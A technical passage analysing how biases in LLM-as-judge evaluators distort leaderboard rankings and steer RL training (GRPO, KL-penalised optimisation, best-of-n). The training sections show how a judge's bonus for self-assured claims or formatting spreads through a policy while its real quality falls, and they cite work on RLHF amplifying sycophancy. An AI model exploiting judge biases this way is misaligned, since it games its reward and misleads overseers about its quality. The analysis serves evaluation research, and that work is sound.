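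Separate calibration for each model didn't reliably fix the comparison either. In biology, the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate calibration sets gave intervals at least about 100 points wide. In law and engineering, it turned Mistral Large's correctly signed raw gaps into estimates of −13.0 and −7.3, again with intervals that included zero. Noise in the separate calibration sets, not sharing a calibration set, caused the correction to reverse these signs. PPI++ came within about a point of the true gap in math. In biology, it got the direction right but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

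Fiedler's result doesn't show how often judges reverse pairs in general, because Fiedler picked two models of similar ability, with a largest true gap of under 5 points. In biology the judges shifted the gap by 16 to 18 points, but that shift would not have changed the order of two models 20 points apart.

### Pairwise comparisons

Asking the judge to choose between two answers doesn't avoid the problem, because the bias affects who wins. Xu and colleagues prove what counting wins actually measures. Suppose each answer has a quality *θ*ᵢ and a feature value *x*ᵢ, and the judge prefers the answer with the higher total of quality, bias and random noise. If the order of presentation is random, position bias averages out. The chance that one answer beats another then depends only on the gap between their totals, and it rises with that gap. So whoever works backwards from the win rates recovers

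apparent quality = *θ*ᵢ + *c* · *x*ᵢ

up to a constant, where *c* is the strength of the bias. A better answer *i* ranks below a worse answer *j* when *c* · (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) is larger than *θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ, which is the same condition as for average scores.

More comparisons bring the estimate closer to apparent quality, which includes the judge's bias. Suppose one system would win 48% of its comparisons against another if people judged them, but a biased judge gives it 52%. After 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result is inconclusive. After 10,000, it is about 1 point, so the evaluator confidently ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

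Xu and colleagues tested this with sets of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer made six statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. About half the answers had padding that sounded authoritative but added no content. Five of the 30 were entirely correct, and the task was to find them. Even with all 870 possible ordered comparisons, ranking answers by their number of wins found only 50% of the best answers with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 56% with GPT-4o-mini. Seven of the fifteen judges found all five, though some were tested on only one to three sets. Some of these seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also seemed to favour elaborate answers, but presumably not strongly enough to outweigh a false statement.

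These results are about single answers, each of which either has the feature or doesn't. A system on a leaderboard has it in some answers and not in others, so its prevalence matters. Say that the judge picks an answer with a claim to be correct over an equally good one without it 73% of the time, which corresponds to *c* = 1 on the log-odds scale. If two systems are equally good on every prompt and make the claim independently of each other, the win rate of the first is

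50% + 23% × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

A system that makes the claim in 90% of its answers would win about 63% of its comparisons with an equally good system that makes it in 32%. If both made it equally often, each would win half. Similarly, the model that Katoch and colleagues fit to pairwise verdicts gives each judge an affinity for each system, but only the difference between the two affinities affects which system wins, so a judge with equal affinity for both does not bias the result.

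Equal prevalence still shrinks the gaps between systems. Suppose one system would win 62% of its comparisons with an unbiased judge, and both systems make the claim in half their answers. If the bias is so strong that the claim decides 95% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the better system's win rate falls to about 57%. It is still ahead, but the bias acts like extra noise in the leaderboard because many verdicts now depend on which answer happened to include the claim.

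### Near-ties and crowded scales

The closer two systems' scores are, the less bias it takes to reverse their order, and many neighbours on leaderboards have close scores. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges evaluate ten systems on three benchmarks, repeating every judgment ten times. Depending on the judge and benchmark, between two and seven of the nine pairs of neighbours were statistically indistinguishable. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so it would remain even with a perfectly consistent judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of individual verdicts changed from one run to the next on two of the benchmarks, but the set of top systems stayed the same every time.

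When two systems are nearly tied, noise of this kind is about as likely to favour one as the other on each fresh set of prompts. A differential bias favours the same system each time, so repeating the evaluation makes the order look more trustworthy than it is.

A ceiling on the scale can reverse a ranking even when the judge applies the same bias to every answer. Suppose half of one system's answers deserve a 10 and half deserve an 8, for an average of 9.0, while every answer from a second system deserves 8.8. A lenient judge adds a point to every score but can't go above 10. The first system's answers now get 10 and 9, an average of 9.5, and the second system's all get 9.8. The weaker system now ranks first, though the extra point would not have changed the ranking if no score had hit the ceiling.

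More often, the systems all score so close to the top of the scale that small differences in bias or luck decide their order. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to rate five models' summaries of long documents from three public collections. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models' overall averages were never more than 0.41 points apart, and every average for avoiding invented content was at least 9.97. On 445 contracts, eight models were scored from 0 to 1 for avoiding invented content, and the highest and lowest scores differed by about 0.002. A bias of 0.003 in favor of the lowest-scoring model would be enough to move it to first place.

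Such scores don't mean that the models are equally good. When Fahimi and colleagues instead counted how many details about people, companies and other entities each summary preserved, the same eight models scored from 0.14 to 0.46 on the contracts. They did not check that measure against readers' preferences, so the wider spread is not yet evidence of a better ranking.

Judges also differ in how closely they bunch their scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several language models score proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen judges, especially the larger one, often gave scores close to 10, while two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. Rewording the grading instructions changed the GPT-OSS judges' scores but hardly affected how they ranked the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9.

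## How well judge-made rankings hold up in practice

Researchers often report that judges disagree with people about many individual answers but still rank systems much as people do. For that to hold in general, judges' biases would have to shift all systems' scores by mostly the same amount, or be small compared with the differences between systems. Some large studies support this, but a preregistered test in 2026 did not.

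### Evidence that rankings survive

Gera and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, or 48 judges counting each way of prompting a chat model separately. Every judge scored 63 systems on the same 500 difficult prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B choosing among five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it put a little over 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. The tenth-best of the 18 models reached 0.78.

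These figures are somewhat flattering because they use the prompt and averaging method that gave each model its highest tau. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) points out that adding systems of widely varying quality also raises the correlation, even if the judge struggles to separate the best ones.

Part of the remaining error differed from system to system. Most judges favoured a system called Athene-70B, often enough to rank it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose errors were spread more unevenly across systems produced worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56 between unevenness and tau.

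Another distortion exaggerates the gaps between systems without changing their order. When people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings (a correlation of 0.55).

*Judging the Judges* (a 2024 paper, not the 2026 one of the same name) found that a judge can rank models well even if its scores are inaccurate. On nine models, the small judge Mistral 7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. That was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo, and better than some Llama judges that agreed with people more often on single answers.

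*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 language models investigate a hacked computer and plan its repair. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each graded the models' reports against 280 checkpoints. Any two judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. The GPT judge was the strictest, but it was strict with every model family, and no judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. The researchers conclude that the differences in strictness don't affect the ranking, as one would expect when a judge lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

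The grading method probably helped. Each checkpoint specifies the evidence a report must contain, so tidy formatting or a confident tone should have little effect on the score. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores, and the expert's scores closely matched theirs (correlation 0.96). However, the models' overall scores ranged only from about 43% to 72%, so adjacent models in the ranking were little more than a point apart on average. If the judges were even slightly stricter with one model than with another, some adjacent models could still be in the wrong order.

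### A preregistered test with human votes

Han and Kim had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. Each pair came from Chatbot Arena with a vote from the person who had asked the question, so judges and voters assessed the same answers. Before the main test, they registered the prediction that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the voters' would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

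The table gives each judge's tau and the number of system pairs, out of 36, that the judge ordered differently from the voters. The last three columns show how much higher or lower the judge scored each company's systems than the voters did, in percentage points, counting a win as 100 and a tie as 50.

| Judge | Tau | Pairs in a different order | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
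|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two judges with the best rankings, weren't obviously less biased than Opus and Sonnet. They differed from the voters by 10 points or more for nearly every company in the table. But the voters had put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three, so these two judges mostly exaggerated existing gaps. The Opus and Sonnet judges leaned towards Anthropic, against the voters' order, and moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. A high tau can therefore mean that a judge's differential bias happens to be in the same direction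 as the real differences. The same judge might do much worse on systems where it isn't.

Han and Kim add that with only nine systems, tau alone cannot distinguish systematic from random disagreement. They simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. The judges' treatment of their own makers' systems is better evidence of systematic bias. Four of the five judges treated those systems differently from other companies' systems by more than chance would explain, although Haiku's preference went against its maker.

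GPT-6 Luna's result, the lowest, needs some caution because the model ran with its reasoning turned off. Without Luna, the median tau would have been 0.78, still just short of the prediction. The voters' ranking is also only one possible target. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that Opus and Sonnet may have agreed with voters less because they gave more weight to correctness than to presentation.

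Collecting more verdicts would not necessarily have fixed the rankings. The voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced it on 22 of those pairs with only 25 verdicts each. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples available (at most 100 verdicts per pair).

### A reversal in search evaluation

The clearest case of a differential bias comes from tests of search engines. Balog and colleagues took 97 search queries for which human assessors had labelled passages by relevance. Several rankers reordered the top 100 results of BM25, a traditional keyword method. Some were language models, and others were "oracles" that used the human labels to put the results in the best possible order, some with a few deliberate mistakes.

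The scores below are NDCG@10 scores for 43 of the queries, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. NDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how relevant the first ten results are, giving more weight to those near the top.

| Ranker | Score from human labels | Score from the judge's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5 (language model) | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
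| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle with one swap (third-best and third-worst result) | 0.824 | 0.827 | +0.003 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

Both oracles beat both language models when scored with the human labels, but lost to both when scored with the judge's labels. The same judge, with the same biases, could rank systems of one kind fairly well, but not a mixture of kinds. Among the six oracles, tau between the human and judge rankings was 0.60 for these queries and 0.87 for the other 54. Across all 14 rankers in the experiment, it was only 0.08 and 0.14.

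Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards rankers built on language models. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the judge raised the score of BM25, a keyword method, by just as much. It therefore still ranked BM25 below the language models, as people did. The oracles differed from the other systems because they copied the human labels, including any mistakes, so every disagreement between the judge and the assessors counted against them. The experiment shows that a judge can reverse a large gap between systems, but real search engines don't have access to those labels, so a judge's comparison of two ordinary ones would probably be more reliable.

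The judge also didn't seem to react to writing style. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, and the perfect oracle's score hardly changed. The difference must come from which passages the judge considered relevant.

### How large the biases are

To measure how much judge biases affect the MT-Bench ranking, Katoch and colleagues estimated the biases and removed them with the combined correction described earlier. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a tau of 0.80, so about one pair of systems in ten changed order.

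That is a substantial change, but it doesn't show that the original ranking was wrong about those pairs. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked at scale whether such corrected scores measure what they should. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a related method that compresses a judge's scores and adds noise to limit the effect of any measured bias. The results correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, depending on the judge and the bias. This correlation, too, measures only how far the results moved from the judge's own ranking.

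Direct measurements of bias seem to contradict each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges they tested, and suggest that the problem has shrunk considerably since 2023. The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* tested five judges and found length biases from −0.12 to +0.44. It also found style biases, which are preferences for Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type over plain prose, from 0.10 to 0.76. All five judges are also among the 21, so the choice of models can't explain the discrepancy.

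| Judge | Length bias, Norman and colleagues (correlation) | Length bias, *Judging the Judges* (net preference) | Style bias, *Judging the Judges* (net preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict for real pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Those answers also differ in quality and in many other ways, all of which affect the verdict. If the longer answers were often worse, the correlation could fail to show a judge's preference for length.

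*Judging the Judges* used artificial pairs of answers in which only one feature was meant to vary. In the length test, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but supposedly no better, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picked the shorter one in 20%, and called a tie in 20%. The score measures how strongly the judge reacts to length when the answers are otherwise equal, which happens less often with real answers.

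Even so, correlations this close to zero are surprising, because if longer answers are better on average, an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat more often. Katoch and colleagues did find a length effect on MT-Bench with the older GPT-4 judge. It is equivalent to the longer of two equally good answers winning about 54% of comparisons when it is one standard deviation longer. Norman and colleagues used a single grading prompt and warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

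Estimates of position bias differ for a similar reason. They ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 among the 21 judges, where 0.192 means that the answer in one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. *Judging the Judges* found a bias of at most 0.04, but it tested position with pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict.

A large style bias need not have a large effect on a leaderboard. Take Gemini 2.5 Pro's net preference of 0.76 for Markdown, and two systems that are equally good on every prompt. By the same reasoning as for pairwise comparisons earlier, and counting ties as half a win, the first system's win rate is

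50% + 38% × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of answers in which the two systems use Markdown. If the shares are 95% and 90%, the first system wins about 52%. If they are 95% and 30%, it wins about 75%. So the preference that *Judging the Judges* measured could be almost harmless on one leaderboard and decisive on another.

Some of that preference may also be legitimate if the goal is to match readers' tastes. Two people compared 30 of the style pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between those four judges and the two people is large enough to suggest that most of the four judges' preference is bias even by that standard.

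### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

When evaluators have no human votes, they often check a ranking by repeating it with a second judge. This catches biases that the two judges don't share. For example, when Llama-3-70B was the only judge in *Decentralized Arena* (2025), it ranked itself and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from the same family, first and second. A judge from another family probably wouldn't repeat that result.

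Checking whether judges agree does not reveal biases they share. If ten judges all added a point when an answer claimed to be complete and correct, they would unanimously rank the version of system A that makes this claim in 90% of its answers above system B, even though B is better.

Real judges tend to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons. Han and Kim looked at 2,351 comparisons in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner. All three went against the human vote in 15.8% of them, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But each comparison had only one voter. If that person picked the worse answer, three good judges would all disagree with the vote without sharing any bias. Han and Kim think this explains a good part of the overlap, since the three judges all reached the wrong conclusion about only one of the 23 pairs of systems on which voters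 had a clear preference. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges voted on 1,460 comparisons from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Requiring two judges to agree filtered out most of Luna's mistakes. Alone, Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and seven of those conclusions were right. When Haiku had to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree made no difference, because both were right about the same 22 pairs and wrong about the same one.

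Two rankings can also agree closely because they share a method. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks models in two ways, by comparing all pairs and by the shortcut of comparing each model with one fixed reference model. The average tau was 0.90 between the two kinds of ranking and 0.48 between the shortcut rankings and the human one. An evaluator who saw only the 0.90 might think the shortcut was reliable.

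*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) shows how judges can agree for the wrong reasons. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked 32 models on writing tasks almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. One task was an investor pitch for an education company in China. The answer proposed for-profit school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. The judges still gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its professional formatting and confident projections. When they had to write out background knowledge about the subject before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

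Song and colleagues repeated the test with this extra step for two of the models, and agreement between the judges fell from about 0.65 to between 0.43 and 0.53. They take this as evidence that much of the original agreement came from shared reactions to surface features. But the new procedure also had the judges write new grading criteria, and different criteria alone would make their scores diverge. Song and colleagues found that giving the judges the same headings for their criteria restored 62% of the agreement. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of a shared rubric on agreement than for the effect of shared biases.

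The problem is worst when a system contains the judge or a model much like it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately absurd example from search, in which an evaluator defines the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, so BM25 gets a perfect score. A language model that selects documents for a search engine and then grades the results is in a similar position. Using several judges doesn't help if they all favour the same documents.

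### When the common-mode assumption is reasonable

A judge's bias is most likely to cancel out when the same version of the judge grades every system on the same prompts, and the systems are of the same kind and write in similar ways. When the systems differ widely in quality, any bias that remains is less likely to change their order. Grading against a checklist of specific facts or actions also helps, because style then has less effect on the score.

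An evaluator can easily check for the effects of some judge biases without human graders, by measuring how often each system uses Markdown, how long its answers are and how often they contain self-praise. If these figures are similar across systems, biases towards those features can't change the ranking much. The check doesn't cover features that nobody thought to measure, so a sample of human judgments is still necessary when systems score close together or come from different companies.

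Even in principle, treating every system the same isn't always enough for a judge to rank them correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that when there are only two possible scores, such as pass and fail, the ranking can be recovered if the judge makes the same errors at the same rates for every system. With three or more scores, that may not be enough. The lenient judge in the earlier example, which couldn't score above 10, shows how this can happen.

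Comparing two versions of one system is often the safest case when the change affects something like which documents the system retrieves, because the versions share a maker and most of their writing habits. But if the new version's instructions also ask for headings and a closing assurance that the answer is complete, both features might go from a third of answers to nearly all of them while quality stays about the same. Most of the measured improvement would then come from the judge's bias.

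## What training compares instead

Training compares a policy's answers only with its other answers to the same prompt. Even if the policy's answers include a claim to be complete and correct exactly as often as other systems' answers do, only some of them include it, and only those get the bonus.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the policy answers one prompt eight times. All eight answers deserve a 6, but the judge gives two of them a 7 because they include a claim to be complete and correct.

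GRPO, the training method described earlier, turns each score into a group-relative advantage. This is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average is (6 × 6 + 2 × 7) / 8 = 6.25, so the two answers with the claim are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are therefore

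with the claim: 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

without it: −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

(Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) simulate the resulting update with a very simple policy in which each possible answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes that answer more probable. If the eight answers are all different, one update raises the number for each answer with the claim by 1.73/8 of the learning rate and lowers the number for each of the others by 0.58/8 of the learning rate. A real language model produces all its answers with the same weights, so an update that makes one claim more likely will tend to make similar claims more likely on other prompts too.

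An offset shared by every answer doesn't change the advantages. If the judge marked every answer to this prompt a point too low, the scores would be 5 and 6 and the average 5.25, but the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. The bonus doesn't cancel because only two of the eight answers receive it.

The advantages would be the same even if the two answers with the claim were worse than the others. Suppose they deserve 5.5 and the judge gives them 6.5. That is still above the others' 6, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation again gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Training then promotes the two worst answers as strongly as it did when they were as good as the others.

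For the same reason, a bonus of 0.1 points has as much effect as a bonus of 1 point when the answers are otherwise equal. But if quality had a standard deviation of 1 point within the group, a 0.1-point bonus would make the advantage of answers with the claim only about 0.1 higher than that of the others, compared with 2.31 higher in the example. So small biases matter most on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus has only a small effect even on these prompts.

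### The effect of one small step

The same reasoning works for any policy, not just for a group of eight answers. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to a certain prompt. The prevalence of the feature on that prompt, *p*, is then the sum of π(*y*) · *f*(*y*) over all possible answers. Suppose that a small training step multiplies each probability by 1 + *η* · (*S*(*y*) − *S̄*), where *S̄* is the policy's average score on the prompt and *η* is the size of the step. Answers that score above average become more likely, answers below average become less likely, and the probabilities still add up to 1. The new prevalence is

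Σ π(*y*) · [1 + *η* · (*S*(*y*) − *S̄*)] · *f*(*y*) = *p* + *η* · Cov(*f*, *S*)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when answers with the feature tend to have higher scores. The score is quality plus offset plus bonus plus noise. The offset is the same for every answer to the prompt, so its covariance with anything is zero, and the noise averages out. That leaves

change in *p* = *η* · [Cov(*f*, *q*) + *b* · Var(*f*)]

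The first term depends on whether the policy's better answers tend to have the feature. The second term is the bias, which depends on how much the feature varies among the policy's own answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, Var(*f*) equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that have the feature. This is half the chance that two answers to the same prompt differ in the feature. If 30% of answers have it, the variance is 0.21 and 42% of pairs differ.

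The formula becomes simpler if *d* is the average quality of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it:

change in *p* = *η* · *p*(1 − *p*) · (*b* + *d*)

The feature spreads if its bonus is larger than the loss of quality it brings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) likewise prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, when training pressure is weak, models learn to agree more with users' false beliefs if answers that agree get a higher average reward than answers that correct them.

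With *η* = 0.1, a 1-point bonus and no difference in quality, one step raises the claim's prevalence from 30% to 32.1%. If answers with the claim are 0.4 points worse, it still rises to about 31.3%. For a length bias of 0.1 points per hundred words, *f* is the word count in hundreds. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 150 words, Var(*f*) is 2.25 and one step adds about two words to the average answer, apart from any effect of quality.

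The covariance formula is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *The Price equation program* (2018) covers the case in which each individual either has the trait or lacks it, so the average is the trait's frequency. Soubki and colleagues derive the equation for language-model training, with answers in place of individuals. They replace the score with the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, so their version holds for any update. It closely matched the changes they measured in small language models. Because the ratio is known only after the update, the equation can explain changes but not predict them.

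The formula with scores can predict the direction of a change, but it assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer freely and in proportion to its score. Real updates don't fully meet this assumption. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO with just two kinds of answer and finds an additional factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which slows the change when either kind is rare but doesn't reverse it.

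Because of the Cov(*f*, *q*) term, a feature can also spread when the judge gives no bonus for it. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". If the policy happens to make the claim mostly in its better answers, the claim will become more common even with an unbiased judge. So a rise in the feature during training is not enough to show that the judge is biased.

The same derivation gives the change in average quality:

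change in *Q* = *η* · [Var(*q*) + *b* · Cov(*f*, *q*)]

Without a bias, quality can only rise, and it rises faster when the answers differ more in quality, but a bias can make it fall. Suppose that 30% of answers make the claim, that these are 0.6 points worse on average, and that quality otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Then Var(*q*) is about 0.116 and Cov(*f*, *q*) is −0.126, so a small step with a 1-point bonus lowers quality by about 0.010*η*. The same step raises the prevalence by 0.084*η* and the judge's average score by 0.074*η*, so someone who watched only that score would think the policy was improving.

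### Variation between systems and within them

In a ranking, the effect of the bias depends on how far a system's prevalence is from the average of the others, but in training it depends on that system's own *p*(1 − *p*), regardless of the other systems. Here are both quantities for the three systems in the running example, with a bonus of 1 point.

| System | Prevalence | Effect on ranking, *b* · (*p* − *p̄*) | Effect on training, *b* · *p*(1 − *p*) |
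|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| B | 32% | +0.02 | 0.22 |
| C | 28% | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The two columns are in different units, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. But if all three systems made the claim in half their answers, the ranking effect would be zero and the training effect would be at its maximum of 0.25.

A bias can also distort rankings without steering training. If one system makes the claim in every answer and another never does, the judge gives the first an undeserved lead of a full point. But training either system on that judge's scores wouldn't change its habit, because its own answers don't differ from one another in this feature. A judge's preference for its own model family would work the same way if it added the same extra point to every answer from a related model, but not if the judge is reacting to wording that only some of those answers contain.

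The bias steers training only when answers to the same prompt differ in whether they make the claim. System A's 30% could mean that it makes the claim in about three in ten answers to every prompt, or that it always makes the claim on medical prompts, which are 30% of the total, and never on others. The leaderboard score is the same either way. But in the medical case, either all the answers to a prompt make the claim or none do, so the bonus cancels out like any other offset. An evaluator who knows only how often a system makes the claim overall can't tell how strongly the bias would steer its training.

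Training speed also depends on the variance of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the judge gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. A biased feature also adds variance. If the quality of A's answers to a prompt had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, quality would contribute 0.09 to the variance of the scores and the bonus 0.21, or 70% of the total. The judge would then distinguish A's answers quite well, but mostly by whether they contain the claim.

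### Where training ends up with a KL penalty

The small-step formula gives the direction in which training moves at first. With a KL penalty, one can also calculate where it would end. Training then maximises the average score minus *β* times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*S*(*y*) / *β*)

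The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows because, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. A little extra probability on answer *y* is worth *S*(*y*) − *β* · log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)), apart from a constant, so this value must be the same for all answers. Solving for π(*y*) gives the formula. Shapira and colleagues point out that the formula describes an idealised policy, which practical algorithms approximate if they run long enough on a flexible enough model.

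An offset multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, exp(*a*/*β*), and the rescaling removes it. A bonus multiplies the weight of only the answers that have the feature, by exp(*b*/*β*). If the feature is independent of quality in the starting policy, differences in quality affect both kinds of answer equally, which leaves

odds of the feature after training = odds before × exp(*b* / *β*)

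Suppose we train system A further on the judge from the running example, with *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.2. To isolate the bias, assume that A makes the claim in 30% of its answers to every prompt and that all its answers to a given prompt are equally good. The odds of the claim start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by exp(5), or about 148, which raises them to about 64 to 1, so A then makes the claim in about 98% of its answers.

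| System | Quality | Prevalence | Common-mode part | Differential part | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after training | 6.0 | 98% | +0.53 | +0.45 | 6.98 |
| B | 6.5 | 32% | +0.53 | −0.21 | 6.82 |
| C | 7.0 | 28% | +0.53 | −0.25 | 7.28 |

Training has raised A's score from 6.30 to 6.98 without changing its quality, and A now ranks above B. The judge ranked the three systems correctly before training, and it still applies the same rule to every answer. But its bias used to shift all three scores by the same amount, and after training it shifts them by different amounts.

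If B and C went through the same training, all three systems would make the claim in about 98% of their answers. Their differences in quality would again decide the order, so the ranking would be correct.

In practice, a policy's answers vary in quality, so training on the judge would also improve their quality. If the quality of A's answers to each prompt followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the same training would raise A's average quality by 0.3²/0.2 = 0.45 points, to 6.45. The judge's average score for A would be about 7.43, which puts A first, above C at 7.28, though A would still be last on quality. More than half of the increase in A's score would come from the claim.

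The outcome depends heavily on *β*.

| *β* | Odds multiplied by | A's prevalence | Judge's average if quality stays at 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 34% | 6.34 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 6.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 6.76 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 98% | 6.98 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 7.00 |

A overtakes B once *β* is below about 0.42. The penalty has so little effect at *β* = 0.2 because A already makes the claim fairly often. Increasing the rate from 30% to 100% incurs a penalty of at most *β* · log(1/0.3), or 0.24 points, and raises the judge's score by 0.7 points.

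Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training has no natural end point. In Rad and colleagues' idealised version of this training, each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(step size × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a 1-point bonus for the claim, its odds grow by about 10.5% per step. Fifty steps take A from 30% to 98%, and another fifty take it to 99.99%.

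The judge can have a similar effect without any training. Some developers have a model write several answers and keep only the one that the judge scores highest. If system A writes eight otherwise equally good answers per prompt, at least one will contain the claim 94% of the time, and the judge will pick an answer that does. Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect of this selection also depends on a covariance within the policy, but the covariance uses a power of each answer's rank instead of its score.

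### A checker whose errors depend only on correctness

Some quite inaccurate judges don't steer training in the wrong direction. Consider a pass/fail checker whose rates of accepting right and wrong answers, *r* and *w*, don't depend on anything else in the answers. For a policy that is right with probability *θ*, the average reward is the pass rate given earlier, *J* · *θ* + *w*, with *J* = *r* − *w*. Compared with this average, the expected rewards are

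right answer: *r* − (*J* · *θ* + *w*) = *J* · (1 − *θ*)

wrong answer: *w* − (*J* · *θ* + *w*) = −*J* · *θ*

With a perfect checker, right answers score 1 − *θ* relative to the group average and wrong answers score −*θ*, where *θ* is the share of answers that are right. An imperfect checker multiplies both values, on average, by *J*, which is the rate at which it accepts right answers minus *w*, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Wrongly accepted answers do no other harm because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the group average removes the constant *w*. If the policy is right half the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers score 0.425 above average instead of 0.5.

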